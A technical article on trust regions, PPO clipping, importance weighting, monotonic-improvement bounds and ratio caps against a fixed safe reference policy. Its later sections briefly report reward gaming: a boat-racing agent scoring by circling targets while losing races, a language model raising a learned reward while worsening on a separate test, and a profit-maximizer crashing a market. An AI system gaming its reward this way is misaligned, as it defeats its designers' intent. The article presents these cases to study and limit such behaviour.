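# Trust regions and clipping as limits on how far a learned policy can move from a safe reference policy

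## Policies, logged data and importance weights

In machine learning, a trust region is the set of decision rules within a stated distance of a given rule. Clipping has the same aim but needs less computation. It stops rewarding a training algorithm for moving a rule far from where it started. Engineers use both when replacing a working system with one that has learned from data. The data usually record only what happened after the old system's own choices, so a new system can look better when evaluated on that data but do worse in use. Keeping it near the old one is a way to limit the loss. The techniques come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The best-known version is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. Similar limits now appear in the ranking of search results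 and the fine-tuning of language models.

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a search engine the situation is a query and the action is a ranking of documents; for a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Write $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ gives action $a$ in situation $x$, and $r(x,a)$ for the reward that follows, say 1 for a click and 0 for none. The performance of a policy is its expected reward, averaged over the situations that arise and the actions it takes in them:

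$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)$$

The old system's log records situations, actions and rewards. The policy that chose those actions is the logging policy, $\pi_0$. A careful log also records each action's propensity, the probability with which the logging policy chose it. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, point out that such a log is biased, because it mostly contains actions the old system tended to choose, and incomplete, because it lacks the rewards other actions would have earned. The direct remedy is an A/B test, which runs the new policy on some of the live users. This evaluates the policy fairly, but it exposes those users to the policy before anyone knows whether it is any good.

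### Reweighting the log

There is a way to answer the question from the log alone. Multiply and divide each term of the expected reward by $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, and the sum over the new policy's actions turns into an average over the old policy's actions:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, r(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; a \sim \pi_0}\big[\, w(x,a)\, r(x,a) \,\big]$$

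The importance ratio, or importance weight, is $w = \pi/\pi_0$. The logged actions were sampled from $\pi_0$, so we estimate the value of $\pi$ by averaging reward times weight over the $n$ log entries, $\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i r_i$. For example, if $\pi$ would take an action twice as often as $\pi_0$, the reward for that action counts double.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many logs equals the true expected reward. This holds only if the logging policy gives some probability to every action that the new policy might take. If the logging policy never takes an action, the log contains no information about that action, and reweighting can't add any. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that in some such cases learning stays suboptimal however large the log grows.

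The logging policy therefore has to randomise. *Double Clipping* (2023) notes that too much randomisation can make the service worse for users, while too little leaves some propensities tiny and occasionally produces an enormous weight. Netflix manages this trade-off by randomising only a small share of its traffic. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), a separate exploration policy chooses among the candidate images and other assets for members in that share, the system records each propensity at the moment it serves the item, and the company uses the reweighted log to compare new models with the one in production.

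### One lucky click

Suppose a news site chooses between two headlines. The logging policy shows the common headline with probability 0.9 and the rare one with probability 0.1. A candidate policy would show each half the time, so the importance ratios are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the common headline and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the rare one. Suppose also that the true click rates, which the site does not know, are 50% for the common headline and 20% for the rare one. Switching to the candidate policy would then lower the average from 0.47 clicks per visit to 0.35.

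In one possible log of ten visits, nine visitors saw the common headline and five of them clicked. The other visitor saw the rare headline and also clicked. The logging policy's observed click rate is six in ten, or 0.6, while the estimate for the candidate is (5 × 0.56 + 1 × 5)/10 = 0.78. The worse policy looks clearly better because of a single click, without which its estimate would have been 0.28. An algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest estimate will show the rare headline every time, because the estimated click rate is then 1.0, although the true rate is 0.2.

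Averaged over many logs, the candidate's estimate equals its true value of 0.35, but with ten visits its standard error is about 0.23, nearly twice the gap between the two policies. A thousand visits would reduce the standard error to about 0.023. However, realistic logs contain many actions far rarer than one in ten, and *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes the method's variance as extremely high even where the estimate is unbiased.

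Errors in the log do more harm when searching for the best policy than when evaluating a single one, because the search favors policies that those errors make look good. Swaminathan and Joachims give an extreme example in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, restated here with rewards instead of losses. There are $k$ situations and $k$ actions, the logging policy chooses uniformly at random, and the right action earns 2 while any other earns 1. If every situation in the log is different, a policy that repeats each logged action has a weight of $k$ on every entry, so its estimated reward is at least $k$, even though no policy can earn more than 2. The algorithm has learned to put probability on the logged actions with little regard for their rewards, which Swaminathan and Joachims call propensity overfitting.

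The weights also provide a check, because they should average 1. A policy whose weights average far from 1 on the log is suspect, and dividing the estimate by that average keeps it within the possible range of rewards. This correction is useful, but it would not have helped the news site, because the candidate's weights in the ten-visit log average exactly 1 and dividing by 1 leaves the effect of the lucky click unchanged.

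A cruder repair is to truncate the weights, counting any weight above some maximum as that maximum. With a maximum of 2, the candidate's estimate falls from 0.78 to 0.48, below the logging policy's 0.6, so the site would keep the logging policy. Truncation also introduces bias, since the estimate now averages 0.29 over many logs, while the true value is 0.35. Many papers call this clipping as well, but it changes only the estimate and doesn't limit the policy, which can still show the rare headline every time.

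### Distances between policies

The site's estimate for the candidate policy was misleading because the policy gave high probability to an action that rarely appeared in the log. This is why researchers measure how far a new policy is from the old one. Three measures are common in this literature, and each is some average of the importance ratio.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average logarithm of the ratio between two policies, taken over the actions of the first:

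$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

Using natural logarithms, the KL divergence between the two headline policies is 0.51 nats. The value depends on the order of the policies, and is 0.37 nats with the logging policy first.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of actions, which works out as half the sum of the absolute differences:

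$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_0) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x) - \pi_0(a \mid x)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_0} |w - 1|$$

The total variation distance here is 0.4, the amount of probability that has moved from one headline to the other. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of this distance is at most half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

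Chi-squared divergence is the average squared importance ratio under the reference policy, minus one:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_0}\big[w^2\big] - 1$$

For the headlines, the chi-squared divergence is 1.78, and nearly all of it comes from the single ratio of 5. Because the weights average 1, the divergence equals their variance, so it is the natural measure of how unreliable the reweighted estimate may be. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) uses the same quantity without subtracting 1, and applies it to how a search engine spreads its users' attention over documents.

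A large ratio on one action does not necessarily mean that the policies are far apart. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes that training might make to a language model. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100 but moves only about 1% of the total probability. Cutting a dominant token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which looks harmless, but moves about 19 times as much probability.

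### PPO's clipped objective

PPO works in rounds. It runs the current policy to gather data, improves the policy over several passes through those data, and starts again. It scores each action by its advantage $A$, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. Left alone, an optimiser would push up the ratio of every action with a positive advantage as far as it could. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore maximise

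$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(wA,\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\big]$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ by the nearest end of it. They suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$, a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

For a good action with an advantage of +1, the objective equals the ratio while the ratio is inside the range, so making the action more likely raises the objective. Above the range, the slope is zero. At a ratio of 1.5, for example, the objective stays at 1.2 even if the action becomes more likely. Below the range, training has made a good action less likely. At a ratio of 0.5, the minimum is the unclipped 0.5, so the objective keeps its full slope, which pushes the probability back up.

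For a bad action, with an advantage of −1, the direction is reversed. Inside the range, making the action less likely raises the objective. At a ratio of 0.5 the objective is clipped to −0.8, so making the action even less likely gains nothing. At a ratio of 1.5 the objective is −1.5, unclipped, and its full gradient still lowers the action's probability. Taking the minimum thus removes the incentive to carry an improvement too far but keeps the incentive to undo a mistake. *The Clipping Function in PPO* (Liu, 2026) shows that the expression reduces to $\min(wA,\, A + \epsilon|A|)$, which caps what any one action can contribute.

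On the news site, the lucky click would count for at most 1.2 times its advantage instead of 5 times. Raising the rare headline's probability above 0.12 would not increase the click's contribution.

### Penalty, clipped objective and ratio cap

There are at least three ways to keep a learned policy "close" to a reference policy, and they have different guarantees, although writers often speak as if there were only one.

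A penalty subtracts some multiple $\beta$ of a distance, usually KL divergence, from the reward. A large enough estimated gain can outweigh the penalty however far the policy moves. In the ten-visit log, the rare headline's estimated click rate is 1.0, against 0.56 for the common one. If the penalty is a KL divergence with the new policy as its first argument, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward shows the rare headline with probability 0.15 when $\beta = 1$, 0.51 when $\beta = 0.2$, and 0.90 when $\beta = 0.1$. Because $\beta$ is hard to choose, Schulman and colleagues also tried adjusting it automatically. They doubled $\beta$ after an update that moved the policy more than 1.5 times a target distance, and halved it after one that fell well short of the target.

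A clipped objective removes the gain from moving the policy further but does nothing else to stop it from moving. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of its teaching material, states that this variant has no constraint at all, and the accompanying code stops an update early if the average KL divergence grows too large. Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Their clipped objective averaged 0.82, their best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and using neither averaged −0.39. These scores measure how well the policies learned, and a policy can score well even when its probability ratios are far outside the clipping range.

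A ratio cap is a limit the deployed policy must satisfy. If the site caps the ratio at 1.2, it checks the finished policy, lowers the rare headline's probability to 0.12 if training has left it higher, and gives the remaining probability to the common one. The cap then holds regardless of what the log contained or how the optimiser behaved. Trust region policy optimisation, PPO's predecessor, is formulated with a similar constraint, on the average KL divergence rather than on each ratio, but its algorithm solves the problem only approximately.

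### Fixed and moving references

All of these limits are measured from a reference policy. A fixed reference stays the same throughout training. Gupta and colleagues apply PPO's clipping to search rankings, using as their fixed reference the ranker that was in production when the clicks were logged. A moving reference is replaced by the latest policy after each update, as in PPO.

The same cap allows much more total movement when the reference moves than when it is fixed. With a cap of 1.2 and a fixed reference, the probability of the rare headline can never exceed 0.12. If the reference moves, the second update may start from 0.12 and reach 0.144. By the ninth update, the site can reach the half-and-half policy, where the rare headline is five times as likely as it was at the start, even though every step stayed within the range. The proofs used to justify moving references show that each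 small step helps, but they don't limit the total distance.

Language-model training often uses both a fixed reference policy and a moving one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a penalty keeps the model near its supervised fine-tuned version while PPO's clipping limits the size of each update. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses an intermediate form. It keeps the reference fixed for a while, then replaces it with a recent snapshot of the model, because the penalty toward the old reference had come to dominate training and progress was slowing.

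Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) point out in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* that the old policy in PPO serves two purposes. It is used to correct for which policy produced the data, so it must be the policy that actually produced them. It also anchors the limit on how far the new policy can move, and they argue that any recent policy can serve as this anchor. On sixteen video games, using separate policies for the two purposes let PPO learn from data up to about eight rounds old with little loss in performance. Qi and colleagues found that the choice of anchor did matter in language-model training, where the text-generation and training software give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Training collapsed when they anchored the trust region to the trainer's recomputed probabilities instead of those that had generated the text.

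A reference policy is safe if its performance is known and acceptable to whoever is responsible for the system, even if it is not harmless. Gupta and colleagues assume that their production ranker is safe because it would already be serving live traffic, and "safe" can mean little more than that here. A logging policy is not a safe reference merely because it produced the log. Netflix, for example, gathers its data with a randomised exploration policy, but a new model has to beat the production policy.

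## The view that small steps from the last policy are safe

A moving reference lets a policy end up far from where it started, and the researchers who developed trust regions did not regard that as a fault. They asked only that each new policy be at least as good as the last. If every update meets that standard, the final policy is at least as good as the first, however far apart the two are. They relied on a proof that a small enough step in the right direction cannot make performance worse. The proof covers tasks that take many actions, where each action affects later situations.

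In such a task, the situation at each step is a state $s$. The policy takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps therefore matter, or 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. Write $V_\pi(s)$ for the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$, and $V(\pi)$ for its average over starting states. The advantage that PPO estimates for each action is the gain from taking it once and then going back to the policy's usual behavior:

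$$A_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V_\pi(s')\big] - V_\pi(s)$$

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) explains why it is risky to update a policy by switching, in every state, to the action with the highest estimated advantage. If the estimates of the old policy's values are wrong by up to some amount, the resulting greedy policy can be worse than the old one by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that amount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 198 times the error.

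### The performance difference identity

The argument for smaller steps starts from an exact formula for the difference between any two policies, which Kakade and Langford prove as a lemma:

$$V(\pi') - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

On the right, the new policy $\pi'$ chooses the actions, but the advantages are those of the old policy $\pi$. To derive the formula, follow one run of the new policy and substitute the definition of the advantage at every step. The sum becomes

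$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r_t + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)\big)$$

Each $\gamma^{t+1} V_\pi(s_{t+1})$ cancels with the term subtracted at the next step. This leaves the sum of the new policy's discounted rewards minus $V_\pi(s_0)$. Over many runs, that sum averages to $V(\pi')$. The average of $V_\pi(s_0)$ is $V(\pi)$, because both policies start from the same distribution of states.

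So if the new policy's actions have a non-negative average advantage in every state, the new policy cannot be worse than the old one, whichever states it visits. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that, in practice, estimation errors almost always leave some states where the average is negative. The outcome then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, which can't be measured directly because the data came from the old policy.

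### Why the error grows with the square of the distance

The standard workaround is to treat the new policy as if it visited the same states as the old one. This gives the surrogate objective $L_\pi(\pi')$, which equals $V(\pi)$ plus the new policy's average advantages in the states the old policy visits. An algorithm can estimate it from existing data, using importance ratios that correct for the change in actions but not for the change in states.

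A robot takes two steps along a ledge. One sidestep is harmless, but two take it over the edge, for a penalty of 1. The old policy sidesteps with probability 0.1 at each step, so the robot falls 1% of the time. If a new policy raises that probability to 0.2, the robot falls 4% of the time, but the surrogate predicts 3%. At 0.3, it falls 9% of the time, but the surrogate predicts 5%. The surrogate therefore underestimates the risk by one percentage point when the total variation distance between the policies is 0.1, and by four when it is 0.2. It counts the extra risk from each step separately, but leaves out the combined effect of reaching the edge more often and sidestepping more often once there.

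The same reasoning works in general. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and $A_{\max}$ the largest absolute advantage. Run the policies side by side on shared random numbers, so that they choose the same action with probability at least $1-D$ at each step. Until they first disagree they are in the same state, and the surrogate makes no error. By step $t$ the chance that they have disagreed is at most $tD$. The new policy's average advantage in any one state is at most $2DA_{\max}$ in size, because the old policy's own average is zero and at most $D$ of the probability has moved. Looking at the wrong states therefore causes an error of at most $2 \times tD \times 2DA_{\max}$ at step $t$. Adding these errors up, with their discounts, gives the bound that Schulman and colleagues proved in 2015:

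$$V(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D^2$$

By Pinsker's inequality, half the largest KL divergence in any state can take the place of $D^2$.

The right-hand side equals $V(\pi)$ when the new policy is the same as the old one, because the penalty is then zero. An algorithm that chooses the policy with the highest right-hand side therefore never chooses one whose value is below $V(\pi)$, and repeating this step produces a sequence of policies that never gets worse. This is the monotonic improvement guarantee, and it is still in use. For example, *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) starts from the 2015 bound to train language models that act as agents.

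### From the proof to working algorithms

Kakade and Langford had already proved a bound of this kind for one special type of update. In their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, the new policy follows the old one with probability $1-\alpha$ and the greedy one with probability $\alpha$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the greedy policy has an average advantage of 0.1 in the states the old policy visits, their formula sets $\alpha$ to 0.00025 and guarantees an improvement of 0.00125. The new policy then follows the greedy one on average once every 4,000 steps.

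The 2015 bound covers any pair of policies, including neural networks, but it is just as conservative. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages of up to 1, the factor in front of $D^2$ is 39,600, so even a distance of $D = 0.01$ gives a penalty of almost 4. Schulman and colleagues found that the steps this penalty allows are prohibitively small. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the algorithm they ran, drops the penalty and limits the KL divergence, averaged over the states in the data, to 0.01 per update. Even if that limit held in every state, the penalty in the bound could reach 198.

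The case for TRPO as used in practice is mainly experimental. In simulation, it learned to balance a pole on a cart and to control a swimming, a hopping and a walking robot. A similar method with a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit learned the two easier tasks but never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. Limiting the divergence in every state was feasible only for the pole, where learning was slightly slower than with a limit on the average. This gives some support for using the average, but only on the simplest of the four tasks.

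Two later papers narrowed the gap between proof and practice. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives a bound that uses the average divergence, the quantity TRPO limits, instead of the maximum. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses such a bound to calculate the most that one trust-region update can lose. If the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon'$$

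where $\epsilon'$ is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $\epsilon'$ is about 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so this limit on the loss is informative only when $\epsilon'$ is below about 0.07. It is a real worst-case guarantee, but a loose one.

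PPO followed in the same year and is further from the theory. Schulman and colleagues describe its clipped objective as a pessimistic bound, but it bounds only the unclipped surrogate. That surrogate can overstate the new policy's performance, as it does on the ledge, and clipping the ratios does not correct for the change in states. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* that the clipped objective does not follow from trust-region theory and came mostly out of experimentation.

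Ao and colleagues also show that a true cap on the ratio, measured from the last policy, can give a cleaner guarantee than TRPO's. In the simplest case, their ideal update multiplies each action's probability by $1+\epsilon$ if its value is above the median and by $1-\epsilon$ if it is below. The average advantage is then non-negative in every state, so by the performance difference identity the new policy cannot be worse, and the proof needs no penalty for visiting different states. But the update needs the correct value of every action, and a neural network can usually only approximate the resulting policy. Once they allow for that approximation, the guarantee again includes terms with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator.

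### The bound for language models

Language-model training usually has no discounting. A model writes a response of up to $T$ tokens and receives one reward at the end, so $\gamma = 1$ and the 2015 penalty is infinite. Qi and colleagues derived a version for this case. Let $\pi$ be the policy that generated the responses, $\pi'$ the updated policy, $R(y)$ the reward for response $y$, $\xi$ the largest absolute reward, and $w_t$ the importance ratio of token $t$. As before, $D$ is the largest total variation distance in any state, where a state is now the prompt plus the text so far. Then

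$$V(\pi') - V(\pi) \;\ge\; L' - 2\xi T(T-1)D^2, \qquad L' = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w_t - 1)\Big]$$

The first term, $L'$, is the surrogate gain, which treats each token's change as if the rest of the response stayed the same. As in the ledge example, an error requires a change at one token and another at a later token. A response of $T$ tokens contains $T(T-1)/2$ such pairs, and each contributes at most $4\xi D^2$ to the error.

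Take a response of 1,000 tokens, rewards between −1 and 1, and a distance of 0.001 per token. This is a tiny change, since at any point in the text at most a thousandth of the probability moves to different tokens. The penalty is

$$2 \times 1 \times 1{,}000 \times 999 \times 0.001^2 = 1.998$$

Average reward can never fall by more than 2, so a bound with a penalty of 1.998 guarantees almost nothing. The surrogate gain can't exceed $2\xi TD$, which is 2 here, so even the best possible update of this size would have a guaranteed improvement of only 0.002. The distance per token would have to be about 0.00007 for the penalty to fall to 0.01.

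Practical settings are far from that. In their larger experiments, Qi and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens and used a total variation threshold of 0.2 per token. With those values, the formula gives a penalty of about 21 million. They also prove a second bound, whose penalty is $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the distances along the response. This penalty grows more slowly with length, but it can still reach 4 in the 1,000-token example. The second bound can limit the size of a loss but can never guarantee an improvement, because the surrogate gain is at most $2\xi$ times the same sum.

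*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tightens the first bound by also limiting the average distance over every prefix of the response. This helps because changes to earlier tokens can affect more of the response. In the example, keeping that average below 0.0001 while still letting single tokens move by 0.001 cuts the penalty from 2 to 0.2, though the penalty still grows with the square of the length.

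### What the bound still justifies

Even when the bound's numbers are useless, it shows that the surrogate gain shrinks roughly in proportion to the step, while the penalty shrinks with the step's square. Suppose an update in the 1,000-token example has a surrogate gain of 0.5 at a distance of 0.001. The penalty is about 2, so the bound allows a loss of about 1.5. An update in the same direction but a tenth as large has a gain of about 0.05 and a penalty of 0.02, so it improves the policy by at least 0.03. Whenever the surrogate points to an improvement, a small enough step is guaranteed to improve the policy, provided the advantages are right. The bound also shows that the relevant distance is from the policy that produced the data.

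Experiments support the general idea that large steps are dangerous, although at much larger distances than the theory covers. Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should have trained it to solve all of them. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even at very low learning rates. The team then looked for the weakest restriction that would prevent the collapse, and found it was enough to block updates to tokens from poor responses once the token's probability had dropped by 0.5 or more. Such updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. With a threshold of 0.8, training collapsed again.

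A drop of 0.5 is 500 times the distance at which the bound stopped being useful in the 1,000-token example. Steps do seem to become destructive beyond some point, but engineers have to find that point by experiment.

### How small steps add up

When the reference moves with each update, the news site could make its rare headline five times as likely in nine updates at a ratio of 1.2. Fifty such updates would multiply an action's probability by $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100, so a token that the original model chose once in 10,000 times could reach a probability of 0.91. TRPO's limit on each update also allows large changes to accumulate. A KL divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.07, so after 15 updates the limits no longer rule out a policy that has no actions in common with the first one.

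Defenders of small steps can reply that the large total change is an achievement if each of the 50 updates improved the policy. This is correct when the monotonic guarantee holds. But when the guarantee only limits the loss from each update, as in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the losses can add up. If each update loses the permitted 0.01, the total loss after 50 updates is 0.5, and the procedure never compares the latest policy with the original.

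It is also uncertain whether the individual steps are small. In *OR ELSE*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) measured how far a language model with about a billion parameters moved from the policy that generated its current batch of responses. They trained it on conversations with human preference ratings, making four passes over each batch, and ran each of four methods three times. Two of the methods were PPO, with the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but judges each response against others to the same prompt instead of using a learned estimate of value. The other two replaced the clipping in PPO and GRPO with a smoother rule called Output Reset.

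They measure drift as the absolute logarithm of the importance ratio, averaged over tokens. The edges of the clipping range correspond to 0.18 and 0.22. Both PPO versions ended training with a drift of about 0.3 to 0.5, so the typical token's probability had changed by a factor of 1.35 to 1.65. For both GRPO versions, the drift was mostly between 5 and 13, which corresponds to factors from about 150 to more than 400,000. Most of that movement must have been downward, since a token with a probability above 1% cannot become 150 times as likely. The smoother rule did not reliably reduce the drift.

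These figures measure movement within a single batch, which is the step that the theory assumes to be small. They show that a policy trained with a clipped objective can still take very large steps. They don't show that GRPO in general drifts more than PPO, because the GRPO runs compared only two responses per prompt and used shorter responses, and Rane and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the difference. They also don't show that the drift did harm. Ordinary GRPO finished with a higher reward score than ordinary PPO, 0.49 against 0.20, but the model that assigned the scores agreed with human preferences on only about 60% of pairs.

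### Errors that small steps do not remove

All of these guarantees assume correct advantages. Schulman and colleagues state in the TRPO paper that their theory ignores errors in estimating them. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) says that such errors often lead to bad updates when a neural network or other approximation replaces exact values, partly because these methods tend to overestimate.

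Taking smaller steps does not solve this problem. If the estimated advantages are wrong by up to $e$, the estimated gain in a given state can be wrong by up to $2De$. That error and the expected gain both shrink in proportion to the step, so a smaller update in the wrong direction still goes in the wrong direction. Smaller steps help only with the error that comes from visiting different states, because the penalty for that error shrinks with the square of the step.

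More data can reduce random errors. Kakade and Langford's algorithm samples enough runs to estimate the average advantage to within a third of a chosen tolerance, and stops once the estimate falls below two thirds of that tolerance. With high probability, every update it makes then actually improves the policy. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) takes a similar approach to accidents during training. Its method combines a KL limit on each update with a learned model that deliberately overestimates the probability of failure, and its bound on the true probability includes a term for sampling error. In five simulated robot tasks, the method had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods. The KL limit can't explain all of this reduction, because the method also rejects individual actions that look too risky.

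Neither approach helps if the reward measures the wrong thing. The performance difference identity holds for any reward, so a series of safe steps can steadily raise a score that has little to do with what anyone wanted. Qi and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model against a learned model of human preferences, using a method that limits each update by its total variation distance. Between steps 150 and 450, the learned reward rose from 51 to 70, but the model did worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of instruction following.

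## The view that a cap relative to a fixed safe policy bounds the damage

If the reward measures the wrong thing, smaller policy updates only delay the damage. Some researchers therefore want a limit that holds even when the reward is useless. They choose a policy whose behavior is already acceptable, keep it fixed as a reference, and cap how often the learned policy can take any action at a set multiple of how often the reference policy takes it. The learned policy can still make mistakes, but only ones the reference policy also makes, and no more often than the cap allows.

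### The ratio-cap bound

Suppose the deployed policy satisfies $\pi(a \mid x) \le \beta\, \pi_0(a \mid x)$ for every action in every situation. Here $\beta$ is the ratio cap, a number of at least 1, and not the penalty weight that goes by the same letter. Let $c(x,a)$ be any cost that is never negative, such as complaints, lost money or injuries. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, c(x,a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \beta\, \pi_0(a \mid x)\, c(x,a) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

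The proof just uses the inequality to replace each probability with a number at least as large, which cannot lower the sum because no cost is negative. It doesn't use the reward or the log, so the bound is the same whether the policy came from a good log, a corrupted log or an adversary who knew the cap. The bound also covers costs that nobody has measured or thought of.

Suppose 1% of visits to the news site lead to a complaint under the logging policy. With a cap of 1.2, no new policy can raise the complaint rate above 1.2%, regardless of the click data. The rate reaches 1.2% if the rare headline causes all the complaints and the new policy shows it as often as the cap allows.

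No weaker limit gives the same protection. Suppose a policy takes some action more than $\beta$ times as often as the reference policy, and that action does 1 unit of damage while every other action does none. The policy's expected damage is then more than $\beta$ times the reference's. This is the argument for limiting the probability ratio of every action instead of an average such as the KL divergence.

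The bound also limits lost performance. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, then the shortfall $r_{\max} - r$ is a non-negative cost, and rearranging the bound gives

$$V(\pi_0) - V(\pi) \le (\beta - 1)\,\big(r_{\max} - V(\pi_0)\big)$$

The news site averages 0.47 clicks per visit and could get at most 1, so a cap of 1.2 limits the loss to 0.2 × 0.53, or about 0.11 clicks per visit. Showing the rare headline with probability 0.12 would lose only 0.006. The guarantee is much looser because the only information it uses about the headlines is the site's average click rate.

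All this assumes the policy takes one action per situation. When one action leads to the next, the cap has to cover the whole sequence, because the ratios for individual actions multiply. A cap of 1.2 on each of ten actions still lets a particular sequence become $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, times as likely.

### What the guarantee takes from the reference policy

A theoretical reason to look for protection outside the reward signal is that the reward an agent observes can differ from the true one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem. In one example, a boat-racing game, an agent scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

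"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any true reward and any kind of corruption are possible, every policy does badly in some environment. Any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy, where regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than one that knew the environment from the start.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. If the true reward in a state is $R$ in the first environment, it is $1 - R$ in the second, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. More data therefore can't help the agent tell them apart, and it behaves the same in both. Over $t$ steps, its total true rewards in the two environments add up to $t$, so a higher total in one means an equally lower total in the other.

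This theorem also applies to capped policies. If the production system works well in one world, then it and every policy close to it are terrible in that world's mirror image. The cap adds an assumption from outside the data, that the reference policy performs well. If that policy has served customers for years, this is much easier to believe than the assumption that the clicks are accurate.

### Quantilizers

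The cap defines which policies are acceptable, but leaves open which of them to deploy. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out the answer in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer sorts the possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share $q$ of a reference distribution, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The probability of each action in that top share becomes

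$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}$$

and every other action gets zero, except that an action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left. No ratio exceeds $1/q$, so the ratio-cap bound holds with $\beta = 1/q$. Choosing from the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much as following the reference distribution, on average, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

MIRI's motivating example is a system that trades stocks to make money and whose utility function doesn't depend on whether it crashes the market. Suppose one in a million of the plans human traders would come up with would crash the market, and that plan is also the most profitable. A system that maximizes profit would always choose it, while one that picks at random from the most profitable 1% of plans would choose it once in 10,000 times.

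Taylor also showed that quantilizers have the highest estimated utility of any policy under this kind of limit. The cap limits each action's probability to $\beta\pi_0(a)$, so the best policy gives the action with the highest estimated utility its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. These actions have a combined reference probability of $1/\beta$, so they are the top share $q$. Any other policy within the cap gives some probability to a worse action while a better one is below its maximum, so shifting probability to the better action would raise the policy's estimated utility.

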